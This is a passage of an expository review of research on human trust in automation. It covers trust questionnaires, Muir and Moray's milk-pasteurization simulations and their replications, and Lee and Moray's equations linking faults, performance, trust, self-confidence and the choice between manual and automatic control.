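Their hypothesis therefore held for one outcome in four. The difference between the first two rows is the most interesting result, because it suggests that being willing to depend on a chatbot and planning to use one have partly different sources. A student might plan to use a chatbot because it has the features she needs, but be unwilling to depend on what it tells her. The third row is less informative, because believing that a tool has the right functions for a task is already close to believing that it is useful.

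Pitts and Motamedi's results do not require a new theory of trust, although they conclude that students have a distinct kind of trust in chatbots, "human-AI trust", that needs one. Lankton and colleagues had noted ten years earlier that both sets of beliefs influenced outcomes in studies of older technologies. A mixture of the two sets, in proportions that vary by outcome, could explain the answers about chatbots. To show that a new kind of trust exists, a researcher would need questionnaire items that are in neither set and that improve the predictions.

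### The Jian scale and the opposite of trust

Engineers and psychologists who study automation more often use a scale by Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury. In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (2000), they objected that earlier researchers had derived their items from theory. They instead collected words that people connect with trust and distrust, had participants rate how closely each word was related to trust or distrust, and then had others compare words in pairs. The results were similar for trust in general, trust between people, and trust between people and machines.

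Jian, Bisantz and Drury grouped the words by similarity into 12 clusters and wrote one item for each. Five items are negative, including statements that the system is deceptive and that the respondent is wary of it. The other seven are positive, including statements that the system is dependable, that it has integrity and that the respondent is familiar with it. Familiarity is an odd measure of trust, because an operator who has struggled with a bad controller for ten years is very familiar with it.

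They concluded that trust and distrust are opposites because words close to one were far from the other. Many researchers therefore reverse the answers to the negative items and average all 12 into a single score. But the participants had rated only words, which doesn't establish how people will apply those words to a particular machine. Even if "deceptive" and "trustworthy" are opposite in meaning, someone could use both to describe different aspects of the same controller.

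A single score can also hide differences. Suppose one operator, on her first day, marks the midpoint of the seven-point scale for every item and averages 4. Another fully agrees with every item, positive and negative. Once his answers to the negative items are reversed, he averages 4.5. Their scores are close, but she has no opinion, while he either has strong positive and negative opinions or tends to agree with any statement.

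The main difficulty in determining whether trust and distrust are opposites is that some people agree with questionnaire items regardless of their content. Scores for perfect opposites should correlate at −1, but random error in the answers would weaken the correlation to −.80 if each scale had a reliability of .80. People who agree with everything weaken it further. A factor analysis may then find two factors, one for positive items and one for negative items, even if respondents have only one attitude.

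Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues tested the Jian scale on AI in *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024). In an online experiment, 1,485 people observed interactions with a trustworthy or an untrustworthy system, either a self-driving vehicle or a chatbot. Their answers fitted separate factors for trust and distrust better than a single score, and the researchers recommended changes to the scale. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), Melanie McGrath and colleagues judged the full 12-item scale a valid measure of trust in AI. They found that a three-item version also predicted people's intentions to rely on an AI system's recommendations.

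The two factors on the Jian scale may reflect only whether items are worded favorably or unfavorably to the system, as with the questionnaire that McKnight and Chervany cited. A better test would add items such as "the system is not deceptive" and "the system is not dependable", and check whether answers group by topic or by the direction of the wording.

Even a clear division between positive and negative items might arise simply because people have different functions in mind. Lacity and colleagues list the difference between trust and distrust among the assumptions that scholars make, and illustrate it with Alice, who trusts Bob to collect her mail but might distrust him to date her daughter. A single line from distrust to trust can represent her opinions if she gets one line for each task. Similarly, an operator who trusts a controller for one function but not another may agree with both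 positive and negative items. The case for treating trust and distrust as separate constructs is strongest when someone both trusts and distrusts a machine for the same function in the same conditions, but none of these scales specifies the function.

### Whether asking creates the answer

People will answer questions about things they have never considered. In a 1980 study, George Bishop and colleagues asked Americans about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and roughly a third gave an opinion. A student who has never wondered whether a chatbot is benevolent can likewise mark 5 out of 7. The participants who rated a hypothetical legal website had no earlier attitude to report.

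High consistency does not answer this objection, because alpha can also be high when respondents form a vague good impression while reading the first item and use it to answer all the others. The order of items may matter for the same reason. The Jian scale opens with its five negative items, so respondents consider whether the system is deceptive before they consider whether it is dependable.

A "does not apply" option would let people decline to judge a pump controller's integrity, and researchers could learn from how many chose it. Researchers can also wait until the end to question some participants. If participants who rate their trust after every run use the controller differently from those questioned only at the end, the questions have changed the behavior that the ratings were supposed to explain.

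The objection is weaker when the ratings follow changes in the machine. An operator may form an opinion only when asked, but if she bases it on what the controller has just done, it still reflects how she judges the controller. Answers invented to fill in a form would not explain why participants in the simulated plants rated their trust lower after a pump began to fail.

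## Muir's theory of trust in machines and its laboratory tests

Bonnie Muir, a doctoral student in Neville Moray's group at the University of Toronto, began the experiments with simulated plants in the 1980s. She wanted to know what operators mean when they say they trust a machine, and how their trust grows as they get to know the machine. In papers published in 1987 and 1994, she answered both questions by combining two theories of trust between people.

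### Three expectations and three stages

Muir took her account of what trust means from Barber's three definitions, which McKnight and Chervany plotted on their grid. Jieun Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020) describes how Muir adapted them to machines.

- Persistence: an operator expects the natural order to hold, so that steam will go on heating milk.
- Technical competence: she expects a pump to deliver the flow she asks for.
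- Fiduciary responsibility: between people, this means putting someone else's interests first. A pump has no interests or duties, so Muir and Moray's questionnaire asked whether it did the task it was designed to do.

Muir based her account of how trust grows on the stages that John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna described in close relationships. A woman might first trust her partner because he acts consistently; for instance, he calls when he says he will (predictability). Once she has taken some risks with him, she trusts him because of the kind of person he is (dependability). Finally, she feels sure that he will go on caring for her in situations new to them both, which her past experience supports but cannot guarantee (faith).

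Muir crossed the expectations with the stages to make a grid. The table below applies it to a pump controller in a milk plant.

| Expectation | Predictability of acts | Dependability of dispositions | Faith in motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Steam has heated the milk every day so far | Steam heats milk by a law of nature | Steam will go on heating milk |
| Technical competence | The controller has delivered the right flow all week | It is a machine one can count on | It will cope with conditions it has not yet met |
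| Fiduciary responsibility | It has always done the job its designers gave it | Its designers built it to serve the plant | It will still serve the plant when conditions change |

Muir's theory predicts that competence accounts for trust in a machine better than responsibility does, and that trust rests first on predictability, then on dependability and finally on faith.

The rows and columns of the grid partly overlap. Muir's entries for competence describe a machine with predictable behavior and a dependable nature, which repeats the column headings. The grid therefore has no clear place for a controller that fails predictably.

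Faith also means something different when applied to machines. In a couple, it is a feeling of security about the other person's motives. Muir defined faith in a machine as an expectation about its performance in future situations, beyond what the operator has seen. An operator could form that expectation on her first day, from the maker's reputation or the manual, so there is no obvious reason why faith should come last.

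### The pasteurization plant

Muir and Moray tested the theory with a computer simulation of a milk pasteurization plant. Other researchers later rebuilt the simulation, and the figures here come from Jieun Lee's version.

Raw milk flows into a main vat. A pump sends it to a heater, where steam warms it, and a three-way valve then directs it by temperature. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius counts as pasteurized and goes to the output vat. Hotter milk has burned and goes to a waste vat, while cooler milk returns to the main vat.

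The operator sets the flow and temperature of the steam by hand. She can control the pump manually by typing in a target flow, or leave it to an automatic controller that matches the pump's flow to the rate at which milk enters the plant. The two tasks affect each other. If she speeds up the pump without adding steam, each liter of milk gets less heat and may come out too cool.

Her score is the share of the milk leaving the main vat that ends up pasteurized, so burning milk or sending it round again lowers her score. She also has to keep about 500 liters in the main vat. If the vat runs dry, the plant shuts down.

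Experimenters can give the pump two kinds of fault. A control fault makes it deliver a different flow from the one requested, and a display fault makes the screen show the wrong flow, even if the pump is working properly. Either fault can be constant or variable. In Jieun Lee's version, a constant control fault adds 10% to the flow, while a variable one adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2%.

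Suppose the operator asks for 20 liters a second. A pump with the constant fault delivers 22, while one with the variable fault delivers between 19.2 and 20.8 about 95% of the time. The constant fault is larger, but an operator who has noticed it can cancel it by asking for 18.2 liters, which she can't do with the variable fault because its error is random.

### Muir and Moray's experiments

*Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reported two experiments with this plant. Fewer than twelve engineering students ran the plant with various faults in the pump. They rated the pump on a questionnaire that asked about their overall trust in it and, separately, about its competence, responsibility, predictability and dependability, and their faith in it.

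Competence accounted for trust best, as Muir had predicted. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even when it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. But ratings of competence and responsibility rose and fell together, which is not surprising, since one question asked whether the pump performed its function properly and the other whether it performed the task it was designed to do. The result is therefore weak evidence that operators care about what a machine can do and not about what it is for.

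Consistency also mattered. According to Lee and See, a small unpredictable fault hurt trust more than a large constant one. Trust also grew with practice when the pump worked properly or had a constant control fault, but not when the fault varied. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of how machines can reassure their users, concludes from the experiments that operators can learn to trust an unreliable system if it is consistent. This is hard to reconcile with the finding about competence. A pump that always delivers 10% too much fails to do what the operator asks, yet she comes to trust it, probably because she has learned to correct for the error.

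Muir and Moray also looked at whether distrust of one part of the plant spread to others. According to *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (Kelly, Boardman and colleagues, 2003), a review for European air traffic management, a faulty display on a pump made participants trust the same pump's control less, although the control was sound. Their distrust did not spread to independent components. Kelly and colleagues warn that distrust that spreads this way could lead operators to monitor good equipment needlessly or override its good decisions. But an operator who sees a wrong reading has some reason to doubt the control too, because she can no longer check the control against the display and both may depend on the same sensor.

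Participants used the automation they trusted and ran the plant by hand when they distrusted it, and trust and use were highly correlated. Muir and Moray treated the two as separate measures, comparing participants' trust ratings with their use of the automation, although the 2017 survey describes them as measuring trust by both ratings and reliance. The correlation would mean little if they had counted use as part of trust.

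Participants also monitored the automation less when they trusted it more. This supports the view that a person's trust can replace her own monitoring, as Ferrin and colleagues argued about organizations. Less monitoring could also increase trust, since an operator who seldom checks a machine sees fewer of its faults.

As trust grew, the best predictor of overall trust was faith at first, then dependability, and finally predictability. Muir had expected the opposite order.

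To find this order, Muir and Moray tested which of the three ratings best predicted overall trust in the first training session, the last training session and the last run with a sound pump. This analysis identifies what distinguishes participants with more trust from those with less, which may not be what their trust is based on. If everyone found the pump equally predictable on the first day, predictability could not explain any difference in their trust, even if it was the main reason they all trusted the pump. Faith might come first simply because people who have seen little of a machine differ most in their guesses about how it will behave in the future.

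### The replication in Japan

Muir and Moray's order was widely cited, but no one tested it directly for three decades. In *Revisiting human-machine trust*, Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with a reprogrammed plant. The lead author is Jieun Lee, not the John D. Lee of Lee and See. *Revisiting Trust in Machines*, an abstract the team published before running the study, predicted that faith would come first, as it had for Muir and Moray.

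Jieun Lee reports in her thesis that she recruited twelve male students at the University of Tsukuba. She had calculated that ten would be enough to detect the early link between faith and trust that Muir and Moray had found. The students trained for at least eight sessions and had to keep their scores above 80% for four runs in a row. They then ran the plant four times under each of the nine combinations of control and display settings (each sound, constantly faulty or variably faulty). She excluded the data from three students who let the main vat run dry, which left nine.

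The table shows how much of the variation in overall trust each rating accounted for on its own.

| Point in the experiment | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use of the automatic pump | 42% | 90% | 45% |
| First training session | 83% | 92% | 69% |
| Last training session | 42% | 86% | 26% |
| Session with a sound pump and display | 69% | 90% | 52% |

Dependability was the best predictor every time, so the students' trust did not pass through stages in either order. Faith may still matter, because nine people are too few to estimate its correlation with trust precisely. The 45% for faith at first use corresponds to a correlation of .67, but the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0 to .92. Jieun Lee also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well models with and without a given predictor fit the data; a factor of 1 favors neither.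 The factors for faith ranged from 0.63 to 2.92, so the data provide little evidence on whether faith contributes to trust.

Part of dependability's lead probably comes from the questionnaire's wording. The dependability item asks how far the operator can "count on the pump to do its job", and the overall trust item asks how far she trusts the pump. Many people would take these for the same question. The faith item asks whether the pump will cope with other system states in the future, which an operator could doubt while trusting the pump today.

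Responsibility also predicted trust better than competence did in eight of the nine conditions, contrary to Muir and Moray's result. Across all ratings, it accounted for 76% of the variation in trust, against 62% for competence. But the responsibility question also covered whether the pump kept up the volume of milk in the system, while the competence question covered whether it produced the requested flow. An operator who leaves the pump on automatic does not request a flow, but has good reason to care about the volume because an empty vat shuts down the plant. Consistent with this, competence was the better predictor among students who ran the pump only by hand, and responsibility was the better predictor among those who ran it only on automatic.

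The faults had weaker effects than in the original. On a scale from 0 to 100, average trust was 83 with an honest display and 75 with a variable display fault, but control faults had no significant overall effect. Most students noticed that something was wrong but could not tell display faults from control faults. Jieun Lee suggests that her default flow of 20 liters a second may have been too low, since a picture of the original plant shows 80. A 10% fault changes a flow of 20 liters a second by only 2 liters, compared with 8 liters for a flow of 80.

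Trust and use were still correlated, but only weakly, at .31. This figure pools 324 ratings from nine people. Three of them ran the pump manually throughout the experiment and three ran it automatically throughout, so their trust could not have predicted any change in use. The correlation therefore comes largely from differences between people, and it is little evidence of whether an operator switches to manual when her trust falls.

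### Why the results differ

Before the replication, Lee and See attributed the early role of faith to the instructions, since Muir and Moray's participants read what the automation was for before they saw it perform. This is plausible, but Jieun Lee's students also began with a detailed manual. If written descriptions explain the difference in results, the descriptions must have differed in content.

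The participants also differed. Muir and Moray studied engineering students, who might have more faith in a machine they have not yet seen work. Long, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* with two more replications, one using engineering students. In both, dependability was again the best predictor at first, and predictability and faith became important later. The use of engineering students therefore does not by itself explain the original result.

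Jieun Lee also suggests that culture may play a part, since surveys have found lower general trust in Japan than in the United States. That could explain lower ratings, but it is less clear why it would make dependability a better predictor than faith. She translated the questionnaire into Japanese, and if the translation brought "count on" and "trust" closer in meaning, that would have made dependability the better predictor.

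She also suggests that people have become used to automation since the 1980s. Her students left the pump on automatic 63.9% of the time, compared with 11.67% for Muir and Moray's, but this gap depends on the habits of a few people. Three of her students never used automatic control and three always did, so the other three must have used it roughly 90% of the time. If those three had used manual control instead, the average would have been about 30 points lower. Another of her suggestions is that the students found manual control difficult and used the controller because they lacked confidence in themselves, which would have little to do with when the study was done.

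Chance alone may explain the disagreement. Both teams chose the best of three closely related predictors using data from a handful of people. At two of the four points in the replication, predictability and dependability were so correlated that the analysis could not reliably separate their effects. In such cases, a small change in a few ratings can put a different predictor first. Three replications now agree on dependability, so Muir and Moray's order looks less reliable, but the same research group ran all three using the same kind of plant.

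### Levels instead of stages

Lee and See had already offered an account that needs no fixed order. They treat predictability, dependability and faith as three levels at which a person can explain what a machine does, and match these to their own three bases of trust, which are performance, process and purpose. An operator can start from any of them, depending on what she knows. Her trust will rest on the controller's purpose if she has read why the designers built it but has never seen it run, and on its performance if she inherits a working controller with a long record and no manual.

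This account can explain both Muir and Moray's result and the opposite one, but unless someone specifies in advance what the operators know, no order of predictors could count against it. One of Jieun Lee's later studies hints at how knowledge might matter. Engineering students ran the plant again, and dependability predicted their trust best at most points, but faith predicted it best when they understood how all the subsystems worked. Operators who understand a machine have better grounds for expecting it to cope with conditions they have not seen.

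A direct test would vary what participants learn before they first use the controller. One group could read about its purpose, another could study a diagram of how it works, and a third could see its past performance. If Lee and See are right, the first group's early trust should rest mainly on faith, the second group's on dependability and the third group's on predictability. The test would need a new question for dependability, because people can count on a pump to do its job without understanding how it works.

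## Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment on trust and control strategies

Muir and Moray compared trust ratings from a few points in their experiments. John Lee, a doctoral student of Moray's at the University of Illinois, tracked trust from trial to trial to find out whether its rises and falls explained when operators took over from the machine. In *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems* (1992), Lee and Moray presented an equation for how trust changes, but concluded that trust alone does not determine whether the operator or the machine runs the plant.

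### Sixty trials and two faults

Participants ran a simulated plant like Muir's, except that it pasteurized orange juice. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the plant as having two pumps and a heater, each of which participants could run by hand or leave on automatic. This gave them eight ways to divide the work, from fully manual to fully automatic.

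The participants were new to the task and ran the plant for roughly six hours over three days. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials of about six minutes each.

Yang and colleagues place the pump faults at trials 26 and 40. Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, report that a pump failed for one trial on one day and for every trial on another. These accounts suggest a fault on trial 26 only and a continuous fault from about trial 40 to the end.

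A faulty pump delivered a different flow from the one requested. Raeth and Reising, who worked for the US Air Force, adapted Lee and Moray's results to fighter cockpits. Their report, *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation* (1998), lists average errors of 15, 20, 30 and 35%. Both Lee and Moray reviewed it, and Moray told Raeth and Reising that each fault combined a constant error with random variation. An operator who asked for 50 liters might get 41 at one moment and 38 at the next. Operators could therefore correct for only part of the error, unlike Muir and Moray's participants with a constant fault.

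After each trial, participants rated "the plant's performance" on a ten-point scale by its predictability, its dependability, their faith in it and their trust in it. The first three are the stages in Muir's theory. Dekarske and colleagues, who quote the instructions, suspect that the wording encouraged participants to tie their trust to performance. If so, the instructions produced some of the relationship that Lee and Moray found between trust and performance.

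Also, the instructions were to rate the system as a whole, although participants chose a setting for each pump and the heater separately. Someone who distrusted one pump but trusted the heater might give the system a moderate rating, which would not predict either choice.

### Faults, performance and earlier trust

Lee and Moray first used linear regression, which estimates how strongly each of several measures predicts another, to identify what causes trust to change. According to *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023), trust was influenced by whether a fault occurred and how well the plant performed. Lee and Moray measured performance as total output divided by total input.

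A faulty pump wastes juice and so lowers performance, but faults and performance can also vary separately. A skilled operator may keep output high despite a faulty pump, and a careless one may burn the juice even when every pump works. Performance therefore depends on both the operator and the machine, and the regression predicts that an operator's trust in the system will fall when her own mistakes lower the output.

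The regression uses only data from the current trial. It predicts the same trust for the first fault-free trial after a fault as for the fiftieth fault-free trial in a row, if performance is the same. To account for earlier trials, Lee and Moray used time-series analysis, a set of methods for measurements taken in sequence. They called the resulting equation a trust transfer function. In engineering, a transfer function relates a system's inputs to its outputs over time. Here the inputs are faults and performance, and the output is trust.

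With the coefficients that Raeth and Reising print, the equation is:

T(t) = 0.570 T(t − 1) − 0.740 F(t) + 0.296 F(t − 1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.013 P(t − 1)

| Term | Meaning | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| T(t) | Trust after the current trial | 1 to 10 |
| T(t − 1) | Trust after the previous trial | 1 to 10 |
| F(t), F(t − 1) | Size of the fault on the current and previous trials | 0 for no fault, then 1 to 4 for the four sizes |
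| P(t), P(t − 1) | Performance on the current and previous trials | 0 to 100% |

The full version has one more term, a random disturbance, for everything else that affects a rating.

The first coefficient measures how much trust carries over from one trial to the next. If an operator's trust is one point below its usual level after one trial, it will be 0.57 points below after the next, other things being equal. In the current trial, each step up in fault size lowers trust by 0.74 points, and each extra percentage point of performance raises it by 0.062.

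The coefficients for the previous trial have the opposite signs to those for the current one because they correct for double counting. The previous fault has already lowered T(t − 1), and 57% of that loss carries over into the current trial, which is too much. For a fault of size 1, inertia alone would carry over a loss of 0.42 points. The correction adds back 0.30, so the earlier fault still lowers trust by about 0.13 points.

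### One fault, worked through

All the figures in this example except the coefficients are invented. An operator has been running the plant at a steady 80% efficiency without faults, and the equation puts her trust at 9.1. A pump then develops a fault of size 3, which means an average error of 30%, and efficiency drops to 60%. The table shows her predicted trust if the fault lasts for one trial and if both the fault and the low efficiency continue.

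| Trial | Trust, fault lasts one trial | Trust, fault continues |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| First faulty trial | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| One trial later | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Two trials later | 8.6 | 4.4 |
| Three trials later | 8.8 | 4.1 |
| Four trials later | 9.0 | 3.9 |
| Eventually | 9.1 | 3.7 |

On the first faulty trial, the operator's trust falls by about 3.5 points. The fault accounts for 2.2 of these points and the lost output for 1.2. If she had kept efficiency at 80%, her trust would still have fallen by 2.2 points. This agrees with Muir and Moray's finding about signs of incompetence.

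If the fault lasts for one trial, about three quarters of the lost trust returns on the next trial, and the rest returns over several more. If the fault continues, trust keeps falling for several trials, by less each time. If an operator learned to work around the continuing fault and brought efficiency back up to 75%, her trust would settle at about 5.4 instead of 3.7.

John Lee's 1992 thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, similarly reports that the effects of both transient and continuous faults in the experiment were spread over several trials. Decades later, Jieun Lee also found in her pasteurizer experiments that trust lost because of a fault could recover once people had again used a machine that worked properly.

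### Whether trust is harder to win than to lose

Yang and colleagues draw a different lesson from the experiment, that trust is hard to build but quick to lose. They report that trust rose slightly after trials with a reliable pump and fell sharply after trials 26 and 40.

The contrast between small rises and large falls is partly arithmetic. If two brief faults each lower an operator's trust by three points, and she ends the experiment trusting the plant as much as she did at the start, she must regain six points over the other trials. Spread over more than fifty trials, this is an average rise of about a tenth of a point. The average would be just as small even if she regained nearly all her trust on the first fault-free trial after each fault, as the equation predicts for a fault that lasts one trial.

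In Yang and colleagues' own experiment, the automation failed more often. Seventy-five people tried to recognize pictures they had seen earlier, with advice from an automated aid that was right 70, 80 or 90% of the time, and rated their trust in it after each of 40 trials. Wrong advice again changed trust more than right advice did. This is better evidence, but wrong advice was still less common than right advice. Even with the 70% aid, if a person's trust ended where it began, the average fall after wrong advice would be more than twice the average rise after right advice.

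They also found that wrong advice reduced trust more when the participant's final answer was wrong too. The aid had made the same kind of mistake either way, so people were partly judging it by the outcome. This fits Lee and Moray's decision to give faults and performance separate terms.

Lee and Moray's equation treats good and bad performance symmetrically, so a ten-point rise in efficiency adds as much trust as a ten-point fall removes. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) proposes a model that switches between several linear equations, so that trust can respond more strongly in one direction than in the other.

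### How far the equation can be taken

The equation goes back only one trial because adding older trials did not improve its fit. Moray told Raeth and Reising that, in this situation, people do not use more than "one back". Every earlier fault still affects current trust, because trust after each trial depends on trust after the trial before it. The finding means that the last rating, together with the last trial's fault and performance, summarized the earlier trials well enough.

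How quickly trust recovers depends on the length of a trial. With a coefficient of 0.57, trust recovers half of a loss in about one and a quarter trials, or seven to eight minutes in the juice plant. Raeth and Reising's simulated combat mission advanced in steps of 12 seconds. If trust carried over from step to step in the same way, a pilot's trust would recover half of a loss in about 15 seconds. Raeth and Reising replaced the previous value of trust with an average over many earlier steps, but John Lee still advised them that the results would be more accurate with the original interval.

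Lee and Moray's coding of fault sizes is also a problem. They coded an error of 15% as 1 and an error of 30% as 3, so in their equation the second fault reduces trust three times as much as the first, although the error is only twice as large. Different codes would have given a different ratio. Raeth and Reising needed a value for complete failure and chose 5, but Lee thought that 5 would correspond to an error of about 45%, and nobody had tested errors that large in the plant.

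The equation also predicts changes in trust better than it predicts the level of trust. The version that Raeth and Reising print predicts trust above 10, the top of the scale, for any plant that runs steadily at more than 88% efficiency.

Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that Lee and Moray did not explain why these influences should add together or test whether they do. They also point out that the equation needs measures of faults and performance, which other settings may not have in the same form. Engineers still use the equation. For example, *Biomimetic Approach to Designing Trust-Based Robot-to-Human Object Handover in a Collaborative Assembly* uses it to calculate a person's trust in a robot from the robot's faults and performance. The general form may apply to robots, but there is no reason to expect that the coefficients from a juice plant will.

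Dekarske and colleagues tested more generally whether a model of trust needs a memory. Eighty people searched a grid for odd circles alongside automated searchers that reported 20, 50 or 100% of the circles they found. The searcher's capability changed from trial to trial for one group and every 21 trials for the other. A model with memory improved on one without it in the group with trial-to-trial changes, though its predictions of the next rating were only moderately better. Memory may therefore matter most when a machine's quality changes often.

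### Manual or automatic

Lee and Moray also studied the operators' control strategies, meaning how they ran the plant and which parts they left on automatic. An operator with a faulty pump can take over that pump, take over the whole plant, or leave everything on automatic and adjust the heat to suit the wrong flow.

Going to manual control helps only if the operator can do better by hand, so trust alone does not determine when operators switch to manual and when they return to automatic. If a pump delivers the wrong flow even when the operator sets it by hand, she may lose trust in the pump and still have no reason to prefer manual control.

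A companion paper, Lee and Moray's *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (1992), compared problems affecting automatic control with problems affecting manual control. Operators switched to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible, but very few switched to automatic control when disturbances impaired their ability to control the plant by hand. Operators kept to manual control even when it led to a catastrophic failure.

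We can learn little about trust from the switch to manual, because these operators, like Inagaki's pilots, had no choice. We can learn more from the failure to switch to automatic. These disturbances impaired manual control, so they gave operators no new reason to distrust the automatic controllers. Trust in the controllers alone therefore cannot explain why people behaved so differently in the two cases. The operators may still have believed they could regain control of the plant themselves. They may also have been too busy to consider switching, or have felt that an emergency was the wrong time to give up control.

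### What the design can show

Because Lee and Moray chose when each fault would occur, they could compare each operator's trust just before and just after it. A sudden fall on trial 26, after many trials without a fault, is hard to explain by practice, boredom or differences between people. The experiment is therefore good evidence that faults lower trust and that some of the effect outlasts the fault. Operators' response to the continuous fault is harder to interpret, because they had already seen a pump fail during the transient fault and this may have influenced them.

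The ratings are weaker evidence about why operators chose manual or automatic control. Lee and Moray controlled the faults but not the operators' trust. A fault might lower an operator's trust and also prompt her to take over for another reason, such as wanting to find out what was wrong. Operators also rated their trust at the end of each trial, after they had made their control choices, and those choices affected what they saw of the machine. To test whether trust causes the choice, an experimenter could give two groups identical machines and tell only one group that theirs had a poor record. But this news might also change other things, such as how closely people watched.

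The worst result of a mistake was spoiled simulated juice, so the experiment cannot show how people behave when they might be hurt or lose their jobs. Participants also had only six hours to get to know the plant. An operator with ten years' experience might recognize a fault as one that clears up by itself and lose little trust over it. She would also know much better how well she could run the plant by hand.

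### Trust together with self-confidence

Lee and Moray proposed that the choice between manual and automatic control depends on the operator's trust in the automatic controllers and her self-confidence, meaning confidence in her ability to control the plant by hand. Two operators might both rate their trust in a controller at 6 out of 10. If one rates her self-confidence at 8 and the other rates hers at 4, the first has reason to take over and the second has reason to leave the controller on.

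This proposal can explain choices that trust alone cannot. A pump fault that impairs both automatic and manual control may lower trust and self-confidence together, giving an operator no reason to switch. Operators who stay in manual control while the plant fails may be overrating their own skill, even if they trust the automatic controllers.

But it is easy to explain any choice afterwards by supposing that the operator was confident or unsure. Lee and Moray could not check their proposal about self-confidence against the ratings from this experiment, because it was not among the four criteria that participants used. In later experiments, Lee asked operators to rate their self-confidence as well as their trust.

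## Trust, self-confidence and the choice between manual and automatic control

In the later experiments of his 1992 thesis, John Lee compared operators' trust in a simulated pasteurization plant's three automatic controllers with their self-confidence and their use of the controllers. He and Moray published the central findings in 1994 in an article with the same title as the thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*. They found that operators were more likely to use automatic control when their trust in a controller exceeded their confidence in doing the job by hand, and more likely to use manual control when their self-confidence was higher.

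Under this rule, a person can misuse or neglect a machine even when she judges its reliability accurately. Suppose a controller holds the flow on target in 90 shifts out of 100, and an operator knows this. She manages 80 by hand but thinks she manages 95. She will tend to switch the controller off, which is disuse even though she does not distrust it. Telling her more about the controller will not help, because her mistake is overestimating her own manual control.

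### Bias and inertia

Two other things affect the choice. Bias is an operator's standing preference for automatic or manual control, whatever she thinks of a particular controller. Inertia is her tendency to stay in the mode she is already in. Raeth and Reising print Lee and Moray's 1994 equation, which combines both with trust and self-confidence. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

Use(t) = φ Use(t − 1) + w₁ [T(t) − SC(t)] + w₂ Bias + e(t)

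Use(t) is the percentage of the work left to automatic control on the current trial, and Use(t − 1) is the percentage on the previous trial. T is trust, SC is self-confidence, and Bias is a constant for each operator. The coefficient φ sets the strength of inertia, w₁ weights the difference between the trust and self-confidence ratings, and w₂ weights the bias. The last term, e(t), is random variation.

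The numbers in this example are invented. Anna and Ben both rate their trust in a pump controller at 6 out of 10. Anna rates her self-confidence at 4 and Ben his at 8. Both have a neutral bias of 50, with φ = 0.6, w₁ = 6 and w₂ = 0.4. If nothing changes, Anna's use of automatic control settles at 80% and Ben's at 20%, although they trust the controller equally.

A fault then lowers Anna's trust to 3, one point below her self-confidence. The difference now favors manual control, but because of inertia she still uses automatic control 62% of the time on the next trial (0.6 × 80 − 6 + 20 = 62) and 51% on the following one. Her use drops to 45% on the trial after that and eventually settles at 35%.

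A bias has a lasting effect. If Anna's bias were 70 instead of 50, she would settle into using automatic control 55% of the time, even though she trusted the controller less than herself.

The equation gives trust and self-confidence equal weight, but Raeth and Reising suggest that separate weights might be better. The equation predicts the same choice for an operator who rates her trust at 9 and her self-confidence at 8 as for one who rates them at 3 and 2, because the difference is the same. But the second operator expects the plant to go wrong in either mode and may prefer to shut it down.

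A 6 for trust also may not mean the same as a 6 for self-confidence. A modest person may give herself low marks for skills that she uses without hesitation. Her ratings would then favor automatic control while she ran the plant by hand, and the mismatch would appear in the equation as a bias toward manual control. Some of the apparent preference could therefore come from how people use rating scales.

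### How much of the fit comes from trust

In the second experiment, the time-series model explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in how much operators used the controllers. These figures are high for a study of attitudes and behavior, where correlations of .30, or 9% of the variance, were once typical. But they apply to the whole model, including inertia and bias, so they do not measure how much of the prediction comes from trust.

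A model can fit an operator's choices very well from inertia alone. Suppose an operator uses automatic control for 20 trials and then manual control for 20. A model that always predicts she will repeat her previous choice will be wrong only once, when she switches. It accounts for about 90% of the variance in her choices without using any information about her trust.

Bias can do the same when people differ from each other but seldom change. For example, six of the nine students in Jieun Lee's replication never changed mode, so one constant for each of those six would predict all their choices of mode.

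A fairer measure of what trust and self-confidence contribute is how much worse the equation fits without them. Even this may understate their importance, because an equation that includes past use attributes part of their earlier effect to inertia. Anna's high use before the fault, for example, would count partly as inertia, although it came from the difference between her trust and her self-confidence on earlier trials. The most informative trials are those where operators switch, because inertia alone would predict no switch. If the difference between trust and self-confidence usually changes sign shortly before a switch, the ratings add information that past behavior cannot provide.

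Lee's third experiment repeated the second with different faults, and the model again described how operators used the controllers, so its fit in the second experiment was not limited to one pattern of faults. Repeating the experiment tests the model more strictly if researchers keep the same coefficients than if they re-estimate them from the new data, because an equation with several adjustable terms can often fit a second set of choices as well as the first.

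In the third experiment, operators' individual biases corresponded to their general attitudes toward automation, so the bias constants probably did not just reflect how people used the rating scales. This fits Ajzen and Fishbein's principle that general attitudes predict patterns of behavior better than single acts, since a bias is a pattern over many trials.

Given this result, how much of the choice between manual and automatic control comes from trust depends partly on how "trust" is defined. McKnight and Chervany would probably call a general readiness to depend on machines a form of dispositional trust, in which case the bias term also measures trust. Lee and Moray use "trust" only for the operator's rating, so they treat that readiness as separate.

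### Whether the ratings cause the choice

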